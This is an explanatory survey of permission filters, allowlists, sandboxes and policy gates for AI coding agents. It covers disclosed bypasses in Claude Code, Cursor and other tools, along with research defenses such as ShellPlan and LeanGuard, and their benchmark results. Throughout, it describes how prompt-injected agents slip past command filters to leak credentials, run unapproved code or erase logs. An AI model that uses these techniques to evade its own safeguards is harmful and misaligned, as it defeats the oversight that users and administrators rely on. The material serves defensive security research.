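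NVD doesn't describe the repair, but the flaw illustrates a risk of judging commands one at a time. Reading a private file is harmless if the contents stay on the machine, and sending data is harmless if the data isn't private, but a list that exempts both kinds of command lets an agent read a private file and send out its contents. The list's author can avoid this by leaving out every command that can reach the network, even those that look harmless.

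Some commands expose private information without opening any of the user's files. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped automatically approving two Windows commands that display which internet addresses the computer has recently looked up. The commands change nothing, so they would pass any "read-only" test that checks only for changes to the machine.

Exceptions for web domains can also be too broad. Suppose a team lets its agent contact every address under a cloud provider's domain so it can download software. If the provider also lets customers store files under that domain, the agent can upload the team's passwords to a stranger's account without contacting a forbidden address. The domain identifies who runs the server but not who receives the data. Lists of trusted hosts in Content Security Policy failed for a similar reason.

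A wildcard in a domain rule also gives an attacker more ways to evade the filter. Claude Code's network sandbox allowed a connection if the host's name ended with a permitted domain. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes how an attacker could write a name that passed this check but that the connecting software cut short, so the connection went to the attacker's server. The wildcard made this parsing mismatch exploitable because the filter had to accept any name with the right ending.

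The flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. Anthropic published the fix on March 27, 2026, and included it in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. The company told the researchers that it had found and fixed the flaw before receiving their report.

An earlier flaw in the same sandbox left some users with no effective network limits from October 20 to November 26, 2025. Security researcher Guan complained to SecurityWeek that the public record named only a software library that most Claude Code users have never heard of, and that nobody warned the users. A team that relied on the limits therefore had no reason to check whether any data had leaked.

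In April 2026, Anthropic added a setting that blocks particular domains even when a wildcard permits them. A team can use it to exclude a file-sharing service from an otherwise trusted domain. But this is a denylist inside an allowlist, so the team has to know about every such service.

Anthropic has also tried to stop users' own allow rules from covering too much. Since August 2026, the text of a permission prompt has to match what an approval would cover, and the prompt omits the "don't ask again" option if it can't display the whole request. Claude Code also now warns at startup about rules that put a wildcard before a subcommand, because such a rule also matches any options that the agent inserts there.

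The strongest change applies when the agent uses a rule. In auto mode, users' allow rules can't on their own approve commands that run arbitrary code, such as language interpreters, shells and the script-running functions of package managers. Chen and Lin explain that Claude Code sends these commands to a second model for review instead. This overrides the very broad rules that many users had written for interpreters. But Claude Code recognizes the commands from the same built-in list in which Chen and Lin found a gap, so a broad allow rule can still approve any that Anthropic left out.

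### Programs that do more than their names suggest

Claude Code also runs commands without approval if a check identifies them as read-only. Many programs normally used for reading can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments, so the check has to examine the arguments too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes how errors in parsing commands, including some abbreviated options, let an attacker bypass the check and run arbitrary code. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.93.

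Similar flaws kept appearing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes another parsing error, disclosed two months later, that let an agent use one common program to run untrusted commands without a confirmation prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a case in which the read-only check missed an option because of how the agent had written it. Eight days later, it changed allow rules for a file-search program to stop them covering the program's functions for deleting files or starting other programs. Each repair dealt with a particular program or notation, and the next flaw involved a different one.

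Li used ParseGap to measure how common this weakness is. The test cases used only programs that the read-only policy permits and came from those programs' manuals, but 55 cases had an effect that the policy prohibits. In 18 of the 55, the permitted program started another program. Li traced the effects to arguments that name an output file, arguments that contain commands, and variables set on the same line.

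All eight products allowed some of these cases. The table shows how many each one allowed. For Continue, Li didn't publish a separate count of the cases that start another program.

| Product | Cases allowed (of 55) | Cases allowed that start another program (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | – |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 7 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 10 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 10 |
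| Roo Code | 41 | 10 |
| Cline | 44 | 16 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 12 |

Good parsing didn't help much. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode had done well on syntax but allowed between 71% and 75% of the argument cases. An early version of Li's filter, which didn't yet check arguments, allowed 32 of the 55. General strictness didn't help much either. Codex CLI held back more harmless read-only commands than any other product with comparable figures, yet it allowed four times as many argument cases as Continue.

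Li selected cases with prohibited effects, so the high counts don't mean that most uses of these programs are dangerous. It is debatable whether every case was the filter's mistake. Li wrote allow rules for the permitted programs as faithfully as each product's settings made possible. A product that applies such a rule to the program with any arguments has followed it correctly. The user who wrote the rule probably meant to allow the program only for reading, but many products have no convenient way to express that. The 18 cases that start another program are the most serious, since the user may have explicitly forbidden the second program.

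Mistral Vibe comes closest to checking what the user meant. It has separate hand-written checks for 15 programs and also looks for paths outside the project, but it still allowed 20 of the 55 cases. Li blames the approach, because checks for dangerous arguments form a denylist and miss whatever their authors didn't foresee.

Qwen Code had the worst score, but it also has a check based on a command's effect. When a shell command would write to a file, the check can treat it as a file edit and apply the user's rules for edits. In Li's trials with complete products, this stopped the prohibited write both times a model attempted it. When models ran the commands Li had requested exactly as written under restrictive rules, no other product's filter blocked any of them. The check works only for effects that the filter can detect in the command, so the filter must still identify which arguments name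 output files.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend three fixes for the same problem in OpenClaw. When one program contains many others, the filter should work out which of them will run before it applies its rules. It should expand abbreviated options as the program does. If a command continues over several lines, the filter should treat it as unreadable and refuse it. The last fix is simple and permanent, but the other two require detailed knowledge of particular programs, which somebody has to keep up to date.

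Deny rules require similar knowledge, because many programs are launchers that start other programs under special conditions, such as with a time limit or as another user. A deny rule that checks only the first word of a command misses the program that the launcher starts. In April 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Code's deny rules to cover commands started through several launchers.

Instead of listing dangerous arguments, a filter can use a positive specification, which lists the permitted ones and escalates everything else. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic did this for one small program that finds where other programs are stored. Claude Code now asks for approval if the agent uses the program with any option outside a fixed set. An overlooked option then causes an unnecessary prompt instead of a missed danger.

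### Commands that nobody listed

Before version 2.3, Cursor's agent could run certain built-in shell commands without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist, according to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026). Built-in commands are simple commands that the shell carries out itself, without starting a separate program. Users couldn't have closed this gap by editing the allowlist. An attacker who reached the agent through prompt injection could use these commands to change environment variables, which are named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts.

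*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Cursor ran built-in commands without a prompt, even for users whose allowlist was empty. Besides the allowlist, Cursor used a service on its own servers to determine whether a command was a real executable program. Built-in commands have no program file, and the service marked them as safe. Users had no allowlist entry to remove, because the exemption existed only in how the service classified commands.

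Environment variables control how many programs behave, including which other programs they start. In some of Lisichkin's attacks, the agent first changed these variables without an approval prompt and then proposed a familiar command. The user saw only that command and approved it, or had already put it on the allowlist, and the command then ran the attacker's code. Other attacks needed no approval, because a built-in command could write to a file or run code by itself.

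In Li's notation, the effect of a command *s* is *Eff*(*s*, *σ*), where the state *σ* includes the environment variables. A user who approves *s* expects the effect it would have in the normal state *σ*₀. If earlier commands have changed the state to *σ*₁, the shell produces *Eff*(*s*, *σ*₁) instead. The command's text is the same in both cases, so neither the user nor a filter that reads only the text can detect the difference.

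Lisichkin, who works at the security company Pillar Security, gives a timeline of the disclosure:

- **August 11, 2025:** Pillar reported the flaw to Cursor, which acknowledged it later that month.
- **September 2025:** Cursor called it a "systemic issue" and said that two major projects were underway.
- **January 2026:** Cursor released the fix. MITRE's record and Lisichkin's article both appeared on January 14.

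The repair took about five months. Lisichkin judged an initial mitigation incomplete because it covered only specific ways of triggering the problem. The final fix reversed the default, so Cursor now requires approval for any command that its server can't classify. MITRE's record lists a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

Cursor also published new guidelines that discourage reliance on allowlists, and it still calls its own allowlist "best-effort". Lisichkin goes further and argues that developers should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. The flaw only partly supports that argument. An allowlist can't protect anyone if another component lets commands bypass it, but the faulty component here was a default that failed open, and Cursor could correct it without removing the allowlist.

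Claude Code had a milder version of the same problem. A command line can begin by setting a variable for the program that follows, and Claude Code's read-only check used to approve some of these lines without considering the variable. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required the user's approval unless the variable is on a short list of harmless ones, such as those for language and time zone. Cursor's fix also leaves unknown cases to the user.

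A list can also miss an object that has more than one name. Claude Code has a check that protects important system folders from deletion, even when an allow rule covers the command. On Macs, some of these folders have a second path, which the check didn't cover until April 2026. In November, Anthropic extended the path checks for two file commands to cover cases where the agent writes the command's full path. In both cases, the lists were correct for the usual spelling, but the filter didn't apply them to the other one.

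A filter may also do less checking when a command is too long or complicated. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* cites a report by the security firm Adversa that very long chains of commands made Claude Code ask the user for permission when a deny rule should have blocked the command. Anthropic's release notes confirm a related fault in the PowerShell tool. When the filter couldn't parse a command, it fell back on a simpler method that weakened deny rules. Anthropic fixed this on April 1, 2026.

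Asking the user is a sensible response to a command that no rule covers, but it is a poor substitute for refusing a command that matches a deny rule. The user wrote the rule to settle the question in advance, and because users approve nearly all the requests they see, asking does not reliably fail closed.

### Exceptions that override a required prompt

An exception can also interfere with a protection its author never meant to change. In one of the eight products Li tested, a user's allow rule could override a prompt another check had required. In another, a matching allow rule also switched off the sandbox.

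According to its documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an allow rule should not override a required prompt. In older versions, however, a user's allow rule could bypass an ask rule set by the organization's administrators. A skill, which is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task and can specify its own permitted tools, could do the same. Anthropic has fixed both problems.

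Other layers caused similar faults. Anthropic repaired several of them within a week in April 2026:

- Compound commands could skip required prompts in auto mode and in the mode that normally skips prompts.
- A hook could turn a refusal into a prompt by answering "ask".
- A hook could change a request after the filter had checked it, and the filter didn't compare the new version with the deny rules.

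In August, Anthropic (2026) fixed another bug, which let hooks that approve actions automatically bypass the limits on tools in internal side tasks, such as summarizing a conversation. The number of fixes shows how hard it is to keep a simple order of precedence when hooks, modes, skills and administrators' settings can all affect the same decision. It isn't evidence that Claude Code is worse than its competitors, because Anthropic publishes unusually detailed release notes.

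Exceptions fail partly because "ask" has two meanings. A default prompt appears when no rule has allowed or denied the action, and an allow rule is meant to replace it. A required prompt appears because somebody decided that a person must review the action. If the filter records both as "ask", a later step has no way to determine whether it may replace the prompt.

One solution is to let each layer return *deny*, *ask*, *allow* or nothing. The strictest result applies, and the default is used only if every layer returns nothing. Suppose an administrator's rule requires a prompt before the agent publishes a package, and the user's rule allows all of the package manager's commands. For an ordinary command, the administrator's layer returns nothing and the user's layer returns *allow*, so the command runs without a prompt. For the publishing command, the layers return *ask* and *allow*, so the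 user still sees a prompt.

Joshi's design rule is that no later layer can turn a refusal or an ask rule into an approval. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed tests of this rule but doesn't satisfy a stricter one, which requires the harness to settle all refusals before it consults the permission mode, a hook, an automatic reviewer or a person. Joshi wants designers to test cases such as an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny rule, and a model that writes "already approved" in the description of its own request.

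Vendors sometimes deliberately let an exception override a user's rules. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic decided that mods, a kind of extension that Claude can write during a session, may use tools without a prompt even if the user's ask rules would require one. Deny rules and the organization's policies still apply to mods. The change reduces interruptions, but a user who wrote an ask rule as a safeguard now needs a deny rule for protection against mods.

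### Who may write an exception

An attacker who can add an allow rule doesn't need to find a flaw in the filter. Coding agents often read settings from the project folder, which may come from a stranger's repository. Joshi therefore requires that an allow rule in a project file take effect only after the user has said they trust the folder. The same requirement applies to other settings that widen the agent's permissions, such as additional folders or a more permissive mode.

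When a team shares its allow rules through the repository, new members have to approve each command until they trust the folder or write their own rules. Trusting the folder activates all the allow rules in it at once, and a user who does this in order to start working probably hasn't read them.

OpenClaw can pass commands to other machines, and the functions that change its approval rules were available through the same channel. Anyone who could send commands through that channel could therefore first give themselves permission to run them. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend removing these functions from the channel and requiring a separate, more trusted method to change the rules.

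Withdrawing an exception can also fail. Before April 2026, if an administrator deleted an allow rule from an organization's settings, Claude Code kept applying it until the user restarted the program. Anthropic fixed this and a similar delay in removing access to folders. An agent may run for hours without a restart, but an administrator who deletes a rule because of a newly discovered attack needs the change to take effect at once.

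### Approval must never relax confinement

The sandbox that Li found switched off is an example of confinement, which limits what a command can do regardless of the filter's decision. A filter's approval is a prediction, based on the command's text, that the command will be harmless. Confinement limits the damage if this prediction is wrong, so it is most valuable for commands that the filter has approved by mistake.

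Suppose the filter wrongly approves 1 in 100 of an attacker's commands, and the sandbox fails to contain 1 in 50 of those. The attacker then succeeds with 1 in 5,000 commands (0.01 × 0.02). If approval also switches off the sandbox, the attacker succeeds with 1 in 100, fifty times as many. The sandbox still confines other commands, but not the ones the filter wrongly approves.

Li therefore proposes that approval should never relax the sandbox. If a user has chosen read-only limits, an approved command must still run under them. This also makes broad allow rules less dangerous, because a rule that covers too much can only skip the approval prompt, and the command still can't write to files the sandbox protects.

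Permission to run a command without asking is different from permission to run it outside a sandbox, and a harness can request the second separately. Designers have an understandable reason to combine them. Some legitimate commands can't work inside a sandbox, for instance because they have to download software, and users who have approved such a command expect it to run. Claude Code lets the model ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Until April 2026, a bug let such commands run there without a prompt, and Anthropic's fix made this a separate decision again.

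Claude Code can automatically approve commands that run in its sandbox, on the assumption that the sandbox will contain any damage. But NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116* lists a security fix for this automatic approval, which had also skipped a check against deleting critical system folders. Corgea attributes a fault of this kind to the order of the code, in which the step that approved sandboxed commands ended the process before a separate safety check could run. A sandbox makes a prompt unnecessary only if it prevents the harm the prompt guards against, and a sandbox that lets an agent write to a folder usually also lets it delete the folder's contents.

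## Defenses that leave only one reading

Even with better parsers and narrower exceptions, the filter and the executor still interpret the same text separately. Some researchers have tried to prevent the two interpretations from differing, either by rewriting the input until it has only one possible meaning or by executing the filter's interpretation instead of the text. All of these designs reject or change some inputs that used to work.

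### A normalizer in the traffic path

Ptacek and Newsham had shown that a passive detector can't always tell how a target will interpret ambiguous packets. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) proposed removing the ambiguity with a traffic normalizer. It sits on the connection between the internet and a site's own network, so incoming packets pass through it before they reach the detector or the target. The normalizer makes sure that traffic can be interpreted in only one way but, unlike a firewall, doesn't decide which services outsiders may use.

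Overlapping fragments can become ATTACK on some operating systems and ATTACH on others. The normalizer holds the fragments until it has them all, assembles the message itself, and forwards the result. It may resolve the overlap differently than the target would have, but this does no harm because the target receives only the normalizer's version. Similarly, when a sender transmits the same stretch of data twice with different contents, the normalizer keeps a copy of the first version and overwrites the second with it.

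Handley and colleagues looked for ambiguities by going through the header of each network protocol field by field. For every field, they asked which values it could hold, how receivers might disagree about them, what a normalizer could do, and what that would break. They identified 73 normalizations and built 54 of them into a program called norm. Some normalizations discard packets that violate the protocol, and others clear a field or reset it to a safe value. They also normalized fields for which they knew of no attack, in case they had overlooked one.

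Normalizing packets that are ambiguous but legal can cause problems. The normalizer can raise a packet's forwarding limit so that it doesn't expire between the detector and the target, but this stops traceroute from working across the site, because that diagnostic tool depends on packets expiring along the way. Packets could also circulate forever if the network contains a loop that runs through the normalizer. Another normalization disables the method computers use to find the largest packet a route can carry. Handley and colleagues left each site to decide whether to use these normalizations.

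The normalizer rewrites ordinary traffic as well as attacks. In 100,000 packets from a research laboratory's internet connection, norm made 112,308 changes, mostly simple ones such as raising forwarding limits. It processed about 101,000 packets a second on a PC that cost less than $1,000. That rate excludes the work of receiving and sending the packets, but Handley and colleagues judged that an optimized version could keep up with a 100-megabit-per-second connection in both directions.

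An attacker can also try to fill the normalizer's memory with unfinished messages and fake connections. Because the normalizer sits in the traffic path, it can fail closed by dropping connections that make no progress, although this may cut off some legitimate users. A restart also erases the normalizer's record of which connections were open. When a packet then arrives from outside for a connection that norm isn't tracking, norm strips out the data and forwards the rest as a probe. If the machine inside confirms that the connection exists, norm starts tracking it, and the sender transmits the missing data again.

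Some ambiguities remain. A sender can mark one character in a TCP stream as urgent. If that character is the "b" in "robot", the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings, which a detector can't determine from the traffic. The detector can follow both interpretations in parallel when there are only two, but if each of ten packets added its own two-way ambiguity, it would have to follow 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

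### Teaching the detector about each machine

Active mapping, a technique from 2003, does not change the traffic. It profiles the site's network layout in advance, along with how each machine handles ambiguous packets. The detector then interprets each packet as the receiving machine would. This adds little work while the detector is running, and traceroute still works.

Handley and colleagues had considered such a database two years earlier and doubted that a large site could build one. The detector would also need a model of every variant of every operating system and application in use, and a routing change inside the site could make its measurements temporarily wrong.

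A filter that imitates a particular version of Bash relies, like active mapping, on correctly predicting how the target will interpret its input. The filter usually has only one machine to model, but a shell's language is much more complicated than a packet header, and an update can make the model wrong. Any error in the model means the filter and the target can again interpret the same input differently. Normalization doesn't require this prediction, provided its output is unambiguous.

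### HTTP-Normalizer

HTTP-Normalizer, which Akhavani and colleagues built for web forms, applies the same idea to multipart requests. A strict parser, generated from the formal grammar in the internet standards, reads the form and stores it in a data structure that holds only the parts a form needs, leaving out deprecated and optional elements. The normalizer then writes a new form from this structure and forwards it instead of the original. It rejects any request it can't convert this way.

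Akhavani and colleagues tested it on 63 of their bypasses, drawn from all twelve kinds of multipart alteration. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, all of which Cloudflare's firewall then recognized as attacks. It also accepted the valid forms in the test suites of three web software projects.

This supports the claim that strict parsing would have stopped the known bypasses, but it is little evidence of how strict parsing would affect legitimate traffic. Test suites contain forms that developers meant to be valid, not the irregular requests that older software may send. The researchers didn't measure speed or cover JSON and XML, which account for most of the bypasses. They also chose not to fuzz the normalizer, arguing that the firewall would block any input that slipped through, since that input wasn't among the bypasses they had found. That follows only if their fuzzer had found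 every bypass.

### ShellPlan: running the approved plan

HTTP-Normalizer still sends text to a server that parses it again. ShellPlan, the command filter that Li designed in response to the ParseGap results, has no second parser. Suppose that the hypothetical word counter `wordtally` can also save its count in a second file. An agent proposes to run it on `notes.txt` and, if that succeeds, to print the project's README file. ShellPlan handles the command line in four steps:

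1. It compiles the line into a plan, which lists each program with its arguments and records how the commands depend on each other. The compiler accepts only a strict subset of Bash and escalates any line that goes beyond it.
2. It checks every command in the plan, including nested ones. The policy must permit the program, and the arguments must fit a positive specification, which states the options the program may take, the values those options accept, and how many files the command may name.
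3. It fills in variables and filename patterns itself, then checks the completed arguments again.
4. It asks the operating system to start each program with exactly those arguments. The shell never receives the text.

A specification for `wordtally` might let the agent choose between counting words and counting lines, and name one file. If the agent adds a second filename, ShellPlan escalates the command, even if whoever wrote the specification forgot that the program can write files.

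ShellPlan's specifications cover 20 common tools. Git needs an extra check because settings in a repository can make it start other programs. ShellPlan reads those settings before each Git command and proceeds only if all of them are on an allowlist. If the policy lets commands write to project files, ShellPlan checks the destination when it evaluates the command and again when it opens the file, in case someone has replaced a folder with a link between the two checks.

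### What Li proved, and on what assumptions

Li proved a single-interpretation guarantee for a formal model of ShellPlan. If ShellPlan escalates a command line, it runs no part of that line. If it admits the line, it starts only programs from the approved plan, and no part of the text goes to a shell. The only exceptions are a few fixed, read-only programs that ShellPlan runs for its own checks.

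ShellPlan can still interpret a command differently from Bash, but it executes the interpretation it checked, so the user gets a wrong result and no unchecked action runs. Li found one such case among 434 admitted commands from a public collection, a harmless command that printed less text than it would have in Bash.

The guarantee doesn't limit what an approved program does once it is running. Li covers that in a separate theorem, which states that a plan made up entirely of specified programs writes only to approved destinations, apart from minor files such as temporary ones for sorting, and starts no programs that an attacker has chosen. The theorem assumes that each program behaves as its specification describes and that the attacker controls only the project's files and the text the agent reads. Installed programs, settings outside the project and inherited environment variables must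 therefore be trustworthy.

Either assumption can fail. In the Cursor attacks that Lisichkin described, the agent changed environment variables before running a familiar program. If another tool in the same harness could do that, ShellPlan would inherit the malicious values and treat them as safe. A new version of a program could also change what an approved argument does. Li checked part of the second assumption against the installed programs. For all 1,213 options tested, ShellPlan correctly identified whether the program used the next word as the option's value, while an earlier version of ShellPlan had got nine wrong.

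A proof about a model also doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. Li's reviews of two earlier versions found 33 faults, including 14 security flaws, eight in the first round and six in the second. Several of these flaws allowed writes outside the permitted locations because a path didn't point where the check had assumed, or no longer pointed there when the file was opened. In the third round, 21 new attacks all failed against the read-only policy, but the review still found one edge case for policies that permit writing. Six security flaws is a lot for a version that had just been carefully reviewed, and an outside reviewer might well find more.

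### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 active cases in Li's six sets of attacks. A filter that escalated everything would get the same score, so the results for ordinary commands matter as much. ShellPlan held back 12 of the 161 harmless read-only commands, or 7.5%. Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI, the strictest of the eight commercial and open-source products on these commands, held back more than twice as many. ShellPlan also wrongly allowed none of the 316 other commands. The products that interrupted users less often wrongly allowed at least 12.

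Li then gave ten models nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks each. Escalated commands failed because nobody was there to approve them. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a filter and in none with ShellPlan, though a true success rate of up to about 4% is compatible with no successes in 90 runs. A test with 250 runs of stealthier attacks also produced no successes.

The ten harmless tasks show ShellPlan's drawback. Six were standard development work. The other four called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, to see whether the models would find another way.

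| Models and tasks | Completed without a filter | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models, standard tasks | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models, unsupported features | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, standard tasks | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, unsupported features | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The smaller models account for 15 of the 19 lost tasks. ShellPlan escalated the first attempt in all 40 runs involving unsupported features, and the models still finished 25 of them by rewriting the command or using another tool. A harness can therefore allow only plain commands and lose few tasks if the model is strong enough to adapt. With a weak model, someone has to be available to approve exceptions, or much of the work fails. The checking took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, which nobody would notice.

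### Commands from recorded sessions

Test commands chosen by a filter's designer may not resemble what agents type. Li therefore fixed a method in advance and replayed 60 recorded coding sessions. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75%. In 12 sessions recorded with OpenHands, an open-source agent, it admitted none of the 108 read-only steps.

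In the 60 OpenHands sessions, the agent began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. This and a line-numbering program that has no specification caused 198 of the 221 escalations. Li considers support for both easy to add, but each addition enlarges the code that has to be free of mistakes. The overall escalation rate was 39%, about five times the rate on the prepared commands, so the 7.5% figure from those commands is a poor guide to how often a developer would see a prompt.

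ShellPlan is even stricter about file writes. Under a policy that allowed changes to project files, it admitted only 2 of 20 ordinary writes, or 4 of 20 under a more permissive version. Many coding agents have a separate tool for editing files, so this restriction matters less than it may seem to.

Li also routed the commands of an unmodified Codex CLI through ShellPlan, and five attacks that worked against the ordinary product all failed. Here ShellPlan ran its programs under a restricted user account but outside Codex's own sandbox, so the trial doesn't show how well ShellPlan and the sandbox work together.

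### Jing's gate for typed actions

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that receives a typed action instead of a command's text. The action is a record with separate fields for the operation, its arguments, the place each path leads to after links are followed, and, if the command gives the program's path, a fingerprint of the program's contents. One of the seven rules the gate applies to this record sorts targets into zones, such as a working area and a protected area, so giving a protected file another name doesn't help an attacker.

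A program can submit typed actions directly, which leaves no shell text to misread. For ordinary commands, a separate component has to parse the text to produce the record. When this component couldn't parse a command, it used to return an empty list of arguments, so the gate had no target to check and failed open. Jing changed the component to refuse such commands.

Jing ran 65 scripts on a Linux machine, 57 of which the gate was supposed to stop. Without the gate, 25 of those 57 had a forbidden effect. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts ran. The gate judged the text of each script, but the shell then ran the original, so this test still involved two readings.

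Eight harmless scripts are too few to say much about false alarms. A gate that wrongly blocked a quarter of all harmless scripts would still let eight in a row through about one time in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). All eight also got through only because scripts were allowed to run when the gate returned "ask". Every harmless script contained at least one line with that result, so a stricter setting blocked all eight. All 532 "ask" results came from comments and lines that the script generator had added, not from real actions. Once Jing removed those lines from the gate's input, the strict setting blocked no harmless scripts.

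Jing is unusually frank about what the gate can't do:

- It judges each statement separately, so it doesn't know about a variable that an earlier statement has set.
- It models only files, and a network request may have no file for it to judge.
- It can't work out which program a bare name refers to.
- It can recognize a renamed copy of a program by its contents, but somebody has to maintain the list of known programs.

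Jing also wrote the rules and most of the tests, so the two may share blind spots. To look for these, Jing used mutation testing, planting 50 faults in the gate. The tests detected 46, and three of the four they missed exposed gaps in the test cases.

The gate used to escalate every action that had no file as its target. In one experiment, Jing relaxed this rule for operations that only print text. This looked safe, but the gate's decision on a recursive deletion changed from "ask" to "allow". The parser had failed to find the deletion's target, and the broad rule had been catching such failures without anyone knowing. Someone who writes an exception can check what the rule was meant to stop and still not know what else it stops. Jing kept the exception, but it no longer applies when an argument looks like a path.

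### LeanGuard and tools it cannot model

A system can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the agent structured tools and no shell. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, check each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. For a call *c*, with *p*, *r* and *f* standing for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to it, LeanGuard decides as follows:

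*allow*(*c*) ⇔ (∃*p*: *p*(*c*)) ∧ (∀*r*: *r*(*c*)) ∧ (∀*f*: ¬*f*(*c*)) ∧ *no errors*(*c*).

An action is allowed only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check finishes without an error. A broad permit therefore can't cancel a requirement, unlike the allow rules that overrode required prompts in coding agents. Rules can also refer to earlier events. A policy might require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or require the customer to confirm the exact change. Each confirmation can be used only once.

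Sankar and colleagues proved that the program making these decisions follows the policy's formal meaning, but not that the policy is right. A language model drafted the rules for one of their two benchmarks, and people corrected them. The guarantee also assumes that LeanGuard receives accurate information about orders, accounts and other records.

For the other benchmark, a security test called DTap, each tool needs a contract that states its effects, and the researchers reviewed contracts for 199 tools. LeanGuard stops any call whose effects it can't determine. These calls, which include general shell commands, made up 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks. LeanGuard doesn't try to solve the problem that ShellPlan addresses.

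In DTap, with five Qwen models, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of that loss came from the policy rather than the checking. The policy let agents read records but not change them, so tasks that required a change failed. In the telecom part of the test, where few tasks involve changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

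Customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, whose policies let agents make changes, give a fairer picture of how much LeanGuard hinders agents. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with a version that told them which rule they had broken, a difference small enough to be chance. When LeanGuard blocked calls without explanation, completion fell to 68.9% and agents repeated blocked calls more often, with 983 blocked calls in total compared with 719 when it explained.

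### Programs that no specification can describe

Some of the flexibility these designs give up is easy to do without. A site can usually manage without traceroute, and an agent can usually rewrite an awkward command. Programs whose whole purpose is to run other code are much harder to give up.

A positive specification works for a program that behaves predictably, but `npm test` runs whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just written. A developer can add the command to ShellPlan's policy, but the theorem about effects does not apply to it. In the replayed SWE-bench sessions, Li tried a policy that also permitted pytest, which runs Python tests. ShellPlan admitted 398 steps, and 44 of them had effects that the policy prohibited, all through test runs. Among the 348 steps that used only specified programs, none had prohibited effects, apart from routine updates to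 one of Git's own files.

An agent has to run tests to be much use for fixing bugs. But if it can also edit the project, it can run any program it can write, however carefully the filter parses the test command.

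## Sandboxes, network limits and reviewers behind the filter

The operating system can limit what any code does when an agent writes it and runs it through a test command. A person or a second model can then review the actions that these limits don't settle.

### How confinement works

Confinement can restrict which files a program may change, which servers it may contact, and which administrator rights it has. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built all three restrictions from ordinary Linux features to test how coding agents perform under company security rules. They made the system folders read-only, sent network traffic through a proxy that blocks unlisted domains, and ran the agent under a user account that can't regain administrator rights.

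Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, as does any program started in turn. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file as it happens, after the shell has finished parsing, expanding and decoding the command. A filter's rules must account for the hypothetical `wordtally` being able to save its count in a second file, whereas a read-only sandbox needs no rule specific to `wordtally` because it refuses to open any file for writing.

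File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Codex applies both limits by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On a developer's machine, it has no network access and can write only to the active workspace. The cloud version has network access while it installs dependencies. It then deletes the secrets it needed for setup, and the agent works offline unless the user turns network access back on. Even then, the agent can't leak the deleted secrets.

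A sandbox confines only the programs inside it. The sandbox built into Claude Code covers shell commands but not file tools, hooks or connected MCP servers, which run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to restrict those as well.

### Harm within the limits

Li tested Codex's sandbox separately from its filter. In read-only mode, the sandbox prevented every lasting file change across 33 attacks from published advisories, 55 harmful uses of permitted programs, and 28 attempts to alter the project. Every product's filter had allowed some of those 55 harmful uses. However, a matching allow rule in Codex could switch the sandbox off. The test counted only file changes, so it doesn't show whether a command could have read a private file and sent it elsewhere.

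Codex has another mode that lets the agent write to the project. In that mode, the sandbox protected Git's own files in all eight cases that targeted them, but it permitted the other 20 attempts to alter the project. The mode has to allow changes to source files so that the agent can fix bugs, and the operating system can't distinguish those fixes from deliberate damage.

Jing ran into the same limit with AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use. Jing translated the typed-action gate's policy into an AppArmor profile and ran the 65 test scripts again. Eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred, although the gate had prevented all 25. The harmless scripts still ran. According to Jing, a profile that grants access to a folder can't stop a program from destroying its contents. The gate has a separate rule that protects the working folder as a whole. Jing designed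 the gate and most of the tests, so the comparison probably favors the gate, but it shows that a filter can stop harm that a sandbox permits.

This kind of harm affected Jing's own records. The log of test results was in a folder that the scripts could write to. In a run without the gate, one script emptied the log, destroying 47 rows, and another added a forged row. The side-effect monitor didn't watch that folder, so it recorded the script that emptied the log as having done nothing. A log is reliable only if the agent can't write to it, and the same is true of backups and the filter's settings.

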